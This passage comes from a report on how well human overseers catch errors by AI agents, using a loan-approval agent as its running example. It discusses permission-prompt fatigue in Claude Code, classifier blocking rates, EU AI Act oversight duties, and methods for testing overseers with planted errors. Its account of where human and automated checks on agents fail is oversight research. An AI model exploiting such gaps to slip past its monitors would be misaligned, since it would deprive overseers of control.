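With the better display, people caught more errors and rejected more correct actions, and both increased by almost the same proportion, so the break-even point hardly moved. Above that point, the better display prevents more errors than the plain prompt, but checking an agent that is wrong 2% of the time would not be worthwhile unless missed errors were much worse than wrong overrides. The comparison is rough because more than a third of the actions in one experiment and half in the other were bad, which may have made people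 suspicious. When errors are rare, people probably catch fewer of them and reject fewer correct actions too.

People may catch few errors when almost every prompt is harmless. In an experiment reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

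Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published these results. The testers' own files were not at risk, and the company does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in this experiment. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its usage data suggest that Claude could ask for fewer approvals by having people review plans rather than individual actions. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Some may simply want a different plan, but such a high rejection rate suggests that users read the plans.

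People can supervise an agent by approving each step (in the loop) or by monitoring it and intervening when needed (on the loop). In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from in the loop to on the loop, though the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The lender therefore shouldn't treat an officer's repeated approvals as evidence that the agent needs no more checks.

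### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Union expects overseers to protect people's rights as well as catch mistakes. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination in hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. In the lending part, each applicant borrowed 100 units, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to repay. The hiring part measured how many sums they could do in five minutes.

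The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out. In 2023, 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had the fair version and some the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned money according to how well an applicant they chose did.

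The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. The generic AI favoured men, and the professionals did too when they used it. Their oversight did not prevent the AI from introducing discrimination, even though they knew about the risk.

The professionals often ignored the AI, so automation bias is not a good description of what went wrong. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The professionals' frequent overrides did not make them good overseers, because they did not override selectively. A high override rate should therefore not reassure the lender any more than a low one.

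The overseers' own preferences also influenced their choices. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences, but their analysis found that preferences influenced choices about equally with either AI or no AI. In interviews, 13 participants said that they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and they wanted to know how their decisions turned out.

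The professionals saw six traits of each applicant and no documents, so they had little evidence for correcting the AI, and less than real loan officers have. But a University of Washington experiment on hiring had a similar result. Participants picked three of five candidates of different races to interview and tended to follow the bias of simulated AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

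### What an overseer needs

These experiments suggest that overseers need to understand the system, have enough time, and see information that the AI did not select. To act on what they find, they also need authority to override or stop the system, and protection when they do. The EU's AI Act covers only some of this. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page concerns the design of high-risk systems, which is the job of the provider that supplies them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of organisations that use them, such as the lender:

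| Need | Article 14 | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Overseers can grasp the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output | Competence and training |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless "support" includes it |
| Independent information | Overseers can detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias | Not mentioned, though users must keep logs for at least six months |
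| Authority | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | Authority, and a duty to suspend a system that may be dangerous |
| Protection | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

It is hard to give people enough time to check an agent's work, even when that time has been promised. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a defect also takes time, so the gap doesn't prove that longer checks find more. An officer who is short of time will rely on the agent's summary, which may be wrong in the same way as its decision. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use an agent that works in a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added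 three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. In a later study by the same researchers, a new display helped 12 people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed errors felt more confident. People often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

Independent information can help people notice when an AI system is wrong. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call screeners at an American child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. The screeners, who could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The lender could similarly show the officer the bank statements first, and the agent's recommendation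 only after the officer has noted the applicant's income.

The overseer needs the authority to stop the agent as well as override individual decisions. If refusals of self-employed applicants double in a week, overriding them one by one will take days, while pressing a stop button takes seconds. The lender also has to decide how people will handle the 400 applications a day that a stopped agent leaves, because an overseer who knows there is no fallback will hesitate to press the button.

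People who override the AI need protection because overrides take up the organisation's time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding carry "no career cost under a throughput metric" (a target for the number of cases handled). If an override adds 20 minutes of paperwork and the officer has a quota of 40 files, the lender in effect rewards officers for agreeing with the AI. The lender can leave overridden files out of the quota and promise not to punish officers for overrides that turn out to be wrong, provided they gave a reason. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but an ordinary override isn't such a report.

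### The Act's dates and its limits

High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to the European Commission's timeline, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. A European lender therefore has about a year to prepare.

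Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the most serious uses.

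The duty concerning automation bias is weak and hard to test. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but awareness did not stop the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment from following an AI that they knew could discriminate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests do not easily cover requirements such as effective oversight. To establish automation bias, a court would have to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable proof. An organisation can avoid some of this difficulty by testing its overseers with planted errors, for which it knows the right answer.

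### Whether varied overseers help

No experiment described here compared a mixed panel of overseers with a uniform one, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between gender and catching hidden defects, but with 23 men, 12 women and one non-binary participant, they could have missed a modest link. German and Italian professionals favored their own nationality, which suggests that the members of a mixed pair might cancel out some of each other's bias, but everyone in that experiment decided alone. A mixed pair would also not correct a bias that both members absorbed from the AI.

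Whether a second overseer helps depends on how the lender combines their views. Suppose two people each catch half of the agent's 8 daily errors and wrongly override 3% of its correct recommendations, independently of each other:

| Rule | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Either of two can override | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Two must agree to override | 6 | 0.4 | 6 |

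If the two people always make the same judgements, the total stays at 16 under every rule. Differences between their judgements therefore make the second rule in the table worse and the third one better. The third rule adds little work for the lender, because the second person needs to read only the 16 or so files a day that the first wants to override. The best partner would recognise the same real errors but raise different false alarms. Another skilled loan officer is more likely to do this than someone who knows little about lending.

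The two-person check for biometric matches works like the rule that either person can override, because one person's doubt is enough to block action. This makes sense when acting on a false match, for example by arresting the wrong person, is much worse than missing a true one. Article 14 requires two competent people but does not require them to have different backgrounds.

### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise bad systems

 

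In the 2022 paper that NIST lists under GOVERN 3.2, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. Worse, a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial system. When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. At the lender, an executive might dismiss the debt adviser's objections to the agent by saying that an officer reads every refusal.

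One reply is that people do sometimes catch errors, as the child-welfare screeners did, and that without them some applicants would have nobody to correct an obvious mistake. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offered another reply in 2023, that people in the loop can serve purposes besides accuracy, such as slowing a process down, explaining a decision, or treating an applicant with respect. An officer who catches few errors may still be worth employing for these reasons. But this second reply works only if the lender says which purpose the officer serves and doesn't claim a gain in accuracy it hasn't measured.

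Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system. Defenders of human oversight accept part of this. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that people should supervise AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand, and an article in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to make such tests compulsory.

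The remaining disagreement is about whether good test results are enough. Green would still want public approval, because a test can show that officers catch errors without showing that the lender ought to use the agent. A private lender is unlikely to hold a public vote, but it could publish its test results and let its panel of applicants comment before it signs the contract. These steps would cause a delay, during which applicants would continue to depend on loan officers, who also make mistakes.

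### Elish's moral crumple zones

In 2019 Elish argued that the person who takes the blame for an accident protects the automated system and the organisation behind it. Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had relied on the misleading panel.

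A loan officer with five minutes per file is in a similar position. If the officer approves a wrongful refusal, the record will show the officer's name, but not the quota or the misleading summary on the screen.

Operators can also be at fault, and excusing them whenever a machine was involved would remove a reason to be careful. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Someone can believe the driver deserved some blame and still object that only the driver faced criminal charges.

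Elish's analysis suggests matching responsibility to control. For each refusal, the lender could record how long the officer had the file open, which documents the screen displayed and how many files the officer had to finish that day. After a wrongful refusal, an investigator could then distinguish an officer who ignored a clear warning from one who had no realistic chance to notice the mistake.

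## Checking whether the arrangement finds problems

A list of the team's backgrounds and a signed table of roles show a lender who is supposed to find problems, but not whether they do. The debt adviser may have said nothing in any meeting, and the loan officers may read only the agent's summaries. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements in which reviewers cannot in practice judge for themselves "fictional human oversight", and recommends testing whether reviewers can change outcomes. The lender can test both its risk team and its overseers, though a badly designed test can make a poor arrangement look good.

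### Estimating how many risks the team missed

Nobody can count the risks a team missed, but the overlap between two separate lists gives a rough estimate. Suppose that one group lists 20 risks, another lists 15, and 10 risks are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's 20 risks. If it also found half of all the risks there are, its 15 risks imply a total of 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

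Together the groups found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different risks, so they probably missed about 5. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the Chapman version of the formula, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end: 21 × 16 ÷ 11 − 1 = 29.5. The usual 95% range is about 23 to 36. The groups have already found 25 risks, so they may have missed between 0 and 11. In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) prefer such a range to a single number.

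The method assumes that the second group is equally likely to find a risk whether or not the first group found it. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. If there are 50 risks, and nobody in either group could recognise 20 of them, the groups could still produce lists of 20 and 15 with 10 in common. The method would then estimate 5 missed risks, when the true number is 25.

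The estimate is too high if the lender chooses groups that notice different risks. Suppose there are 40 risks, half technical and half concerning households. Engineers find 80% of the technical risks and 20% of the household risks, 20 in all. Debt advisers find 15% of the technical risks and 60% of the household risks, 15 in all. On average the two lists would share about 5 risks, so the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. The lender would think it had missed 30 risks when it had missed 10. For this test it should therefore divide its people into two groups with a similar mix of backgrounds, and keep both from working through the same checklist. This does not remove the blind spots of the team as a whole.

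Someone also has to decide which entries describe the same risk. "Misreads irregular income" and "treats a slow January as unemployment" could count as one risk or two. If the person comparing the lists finds 8 matches instead of 10, the estimated number of missed risks rises from 5 to more than 10, and with 12 matches it falls to 2.

### What software inspectors learned

Software engineers use capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. Stephen Eick and colleagues first applied it to design reviews in the early 1990s. Nobody knew the true number of defects in those designs, so the researchers could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

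Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested the method more strictly in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. They used data from software professionals at NASA who inspected requirements documents with a known number of defects, such as a cash machine specification with 29. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough. With four or five, the best versions had a typical error of 5% to 16%.

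Capture-recapture may still be useful with only two inspectors. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) reports a simulation in which a model allowing for inspectors' unequal ability led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than a policy of never repeating one. But *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) notes that practical experience with the method was scarce even after a decade of research.

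The lender can use more than two lists, because its team members each write one before they meet. For four or five inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife. In its simplest form, it takes the number of different risks found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one person named, where k is the number of people. If five members list 25 different risks, and only one person named each of 10 of them, the estimated total is

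25 + 10 × 4/5 = 33

The estimate assumes that if many risks were each noticed by only one person, there are probably others that nobody noticed. In a team of specialists, many risks will be noticed by only one person anyway, so the lender's estimate may be too high. The NASA inspectors were all software professionals, and differences in their ability mattered little. The lender can reasonably use the estimate to decide whether to bring in another person or hold another round, but it shouldn't tell a regulator that it has found 76% of the risks.

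### Counting what each person adds

The same lists show who contributed risks that nobody else noticed. The lender can then count how many of those were serious and how many changed a decision, for example by leading to a new test or a delay. These figures are invented:

| Member | Risks listed | Named by nobody else | Of those, serious | Of those, changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
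| Security specialist | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lawyer | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Former loan officer | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt adviser | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The engineer listed the most risks, but the team would have missed only two minor ones without that list, while the debt adviser listed the fewest and contributed two serious ones.

An experiment with AI reviewers shows that total and unique counts can rank reviewers differently. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems or settings look for them. The best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, caught 57, fewer than several of the others, but it found the most errors that no other system caught. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no additional errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the lender should,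 because a person can easily name unique risks by listing far-fetched ones. Whoever rates how serious the risks are should therefore not know who raised them.

Unique counts also depend on who else is in the team. If the lender had two former loan officers who noticed the same things, each would have a unique count of zero, and the lender might conclude that it needed neither. It should therefore also work out what the team would lose if both left. It should not tie anyone's pay to the counts, because people would then have a reason to keep an idea from colleagues until it was on their own list.

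### Comparing the register with later events

After a year of operation, the lender can compare its complaints, corrected refusals and security incidents with the risk register as it stood before each one happened. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, did something similar for listed companies. They took 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm, and checked whether the company responsible had named that type of risk in its US securities filings before the incident and whether it did so afterwards. Their four categories would also work for a register:

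| Category | Named before | Named after | Share of incidents | What the lender should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 44.5% | Why did our response not prevent it? |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 5.2% | Who could have told us earlier? |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 0.4% | Who removed it, and why? |
| Missed | No | No | 50.0% | Why is it still not in the register? |

Companies had named the risk in earlier filings for 58% of incidents involving AI systems they supplied, but for only 24% of incidents involving systems they merely used, as the lender does. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. These figures don't measure how well the companies foresaw harm, because securities law requires them to report risks that matter to investors, and they may have known about others they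 left out.

The result also depends on how loosely one matches incidents with risks. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched them by 24 types of risk, 50% of incidents were missed. When they counted any mention of harm from AI as a match, the share fell to 26%. An entry such as "the agent may make mistakes" would cover almost every complaint the lender receives, so the lender should require each entry to name the specific harm and who suffers it.

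Incident records also undercount harms that build up slowly, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that people report AI harms so rarely that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably understates most kinds of harm. At the lender, applicants who have stopped opening their post will not write to complain, so the lender could telephone a random sample of people whose applications it closed and ask what happened. A risk in the register that never led to an incident is also hard to interpret, because it may have been a false alarm or the lender may have prevented the incident.

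### Planting errors in the overseers' work

The lender can plant errors and count how many its loan officers miss. Counting only the real errors they catch wouldn't show how many they missed. Many airports test screeners this way, using software that projects images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

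*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for the people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies, and reports finding no published test of this kind. Anthropic states that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

The lender could take old applications whose right answer it is sure of, give them invented names, attach a wrong recommendation from the agent, and add them to the officers' normal queue. A block would stop any letter from going out. Officers should know that these tests happen, but not when. An error counts as caught only if the officer changes the outcome, because a doubt the officer doesn't act on doesn't help the applicant.

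Suppose the officers catch 15 of 30 planted errors. If p is the share caught and n the number planted, the 95% range is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.25/30) = 0.5 ± 0.18

The officers' true catch rate could thus be anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds. More planted errors narrow the range, but slowly:

| Planted | Caught | Range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
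| 30 | 15 | 32% to 68% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

About 100 planted errors is a sensible minimum. If the lender handles 400 recommendations a day, it can plant two errors a day and reach 100 in ten weeks, while raising the share of wrong recommendations only from 2% to about 2.5%. Planting many more each day would finish the test sooner, but people detect more errors when errors are common, so the result would overstate the usual detection rate. The test also gives only a rough estimate for each officer. If ten officers share the 100 planted errors and one of them catches 5 out of 10, that officer's true rate could be anything from about 20% to 80%.

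The lender also needs to know how often officers override correct recommendations, since too many overrides can cancel the benefit of checking. To measure this, it could include 200 old files with correct recommendations. If officers override 6 of them, the rate is 3%, with a range of about 1.4% to 6.4%, using a formula better suited to small percentages. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and officers catch half of its errors, the break-even point is 1%, and even the bottom of the range is above that.

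Planted errors are often too easy to find. Airport screeners judged that 34% of the projected images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore notice that an image is fake without recognizing the threat in it. Litvak's first set of errors was also too easy for the AI systems, so he made harder ones by deleting information. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. The lender should therefore remove a page from some bank statements as well as change figures in others.

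A test of the arrangement should also vary the size of the planted errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 experts an AI's ratings of teaching videos on a five-point scale, including 26 planted wrong ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They objected to 29% of the ratings wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four.

Review times help explain the results, especially if the lender also records which documents the officer opened. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial statements that contained planted errors. It caught 32% of them when it could look up one line of the original, 48% with three lines and 100% with nine. People may behave differently, but an officer who never opens the bank statements has little chance of noticing a missing page.

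The lender can run a drill for the overseer, who monitors the agent instead of reading each file. It could simulate a doubling in refusals of self-employed applicants, then time how long it takes for the alert to appear, for the overseer to start looking, and for somebody to stop the agent. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding the three delays into a single measure, but the lender should also record each one to see which is longest. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the agent took another two and a half hours, so a faster alert would have made little difference.

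### Comparing teams fairly

None of these tests shows whether a differently composed team would have done better. Finding that out requires comparing teams, which a lender with a single agent can't do, but a bank with two hundred AI systems, a regulator or a group of lenders could.

The organiser would assign each system at random to one of two kinds of team, such as five engineers, or three engineers with a loan officer and a debt adviser. Random assignment prevents managers from sending the most worrying systems to the mixed teams, which would then find more risks because there were more to find. All teams need the same number of people, documents and hours, since a team that talks for longer will probably list more risks. There should be several teams of each kind, because a difference between just two teams may only reflect one unusually good engineer. An employer can vary job experience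 in this way, but under US law it cannot assign staff by race or sex.

A third kind of team could have five engineers and a written list from a debt adviser, whose hours would count towards the total. If this team did as well as the mixed teams, organisations could get the benefit through consultation, without changing who attends the meeting.

Assessors then score the lists without knowing which kind of team wrote them. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, offers a model for this step. The same three experts scored all 280 pieces of work on the same criteria, without knowing how each was produced, and the study reports how far they agreed. For risk lists, someone should first retype every entry in a uniform style. The assessors should come from different professions, and should count implausible risks as well as serious ones. Blinding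 won't be perfect, because the content of an entry can hint at who wrote it. An entry about unopened post, for example, suggests that a debt adviser was on the team.

The number of systems depends on the size of the difference one hopes to detect. Suppose teams find 12 serious risks on average, with a standard deviation of 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d risks, each kind of team has to assess about

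2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² ÷ d²

systems. That is 16 systems for a difference of four risks, but 63 for a difference of two. The organisers can reduce these numbers by giving every system to both kinds of team, because differences between systems then matter less.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor can learn more from records that people made as they worked than from a policy written afterwards. For defects in AI output, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether a person reviewed the output, how much AI helped with the review, what the defect was, how serious it was, and whether someone found it during the review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. A lender's auditor could ask for these details on a random sample of applications, and also for:

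- each member's own list of risks, with a date before the first meeting;
- every earlier version of the register, with the reason for each change;
- the objections that members raised and the written answers;
- the results of planted-error tests, including the number planted and the number of correct recommendations overridden;
- incidents and complaints, matched with the version of the register in force at the time;
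- each occasion when somebody stopped the agent or asked for a delay, and what happened next.

Copied text is one sign that a risk register was filled in only as a formality. Among the model cards that Rao and colleagues collected, 96% of the sections on risk were exact duplicates, so an auditor should compare the lender's register with the supplier's template. Another sign is a register that doesn't change when something goes wrong. In 45% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classed as covered, the company left its description of the risk unchanged in the next filing, and in another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about that type of risk.

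An auditor should also be suspicious if no member ever disagreed, if officers approve complicated files in a few seconds, or if no risk has ever changed a decision. A perfect score on planted errors is suspicious too, since the errors may have been obvious or somebody may have warned the officers. Any of these can have an innocent explanation, especially for a simple system that can do little harm. The auditor can check by picking a serious risk from the register and asking to see who raised it, what test followed and what the lender changed as a result.
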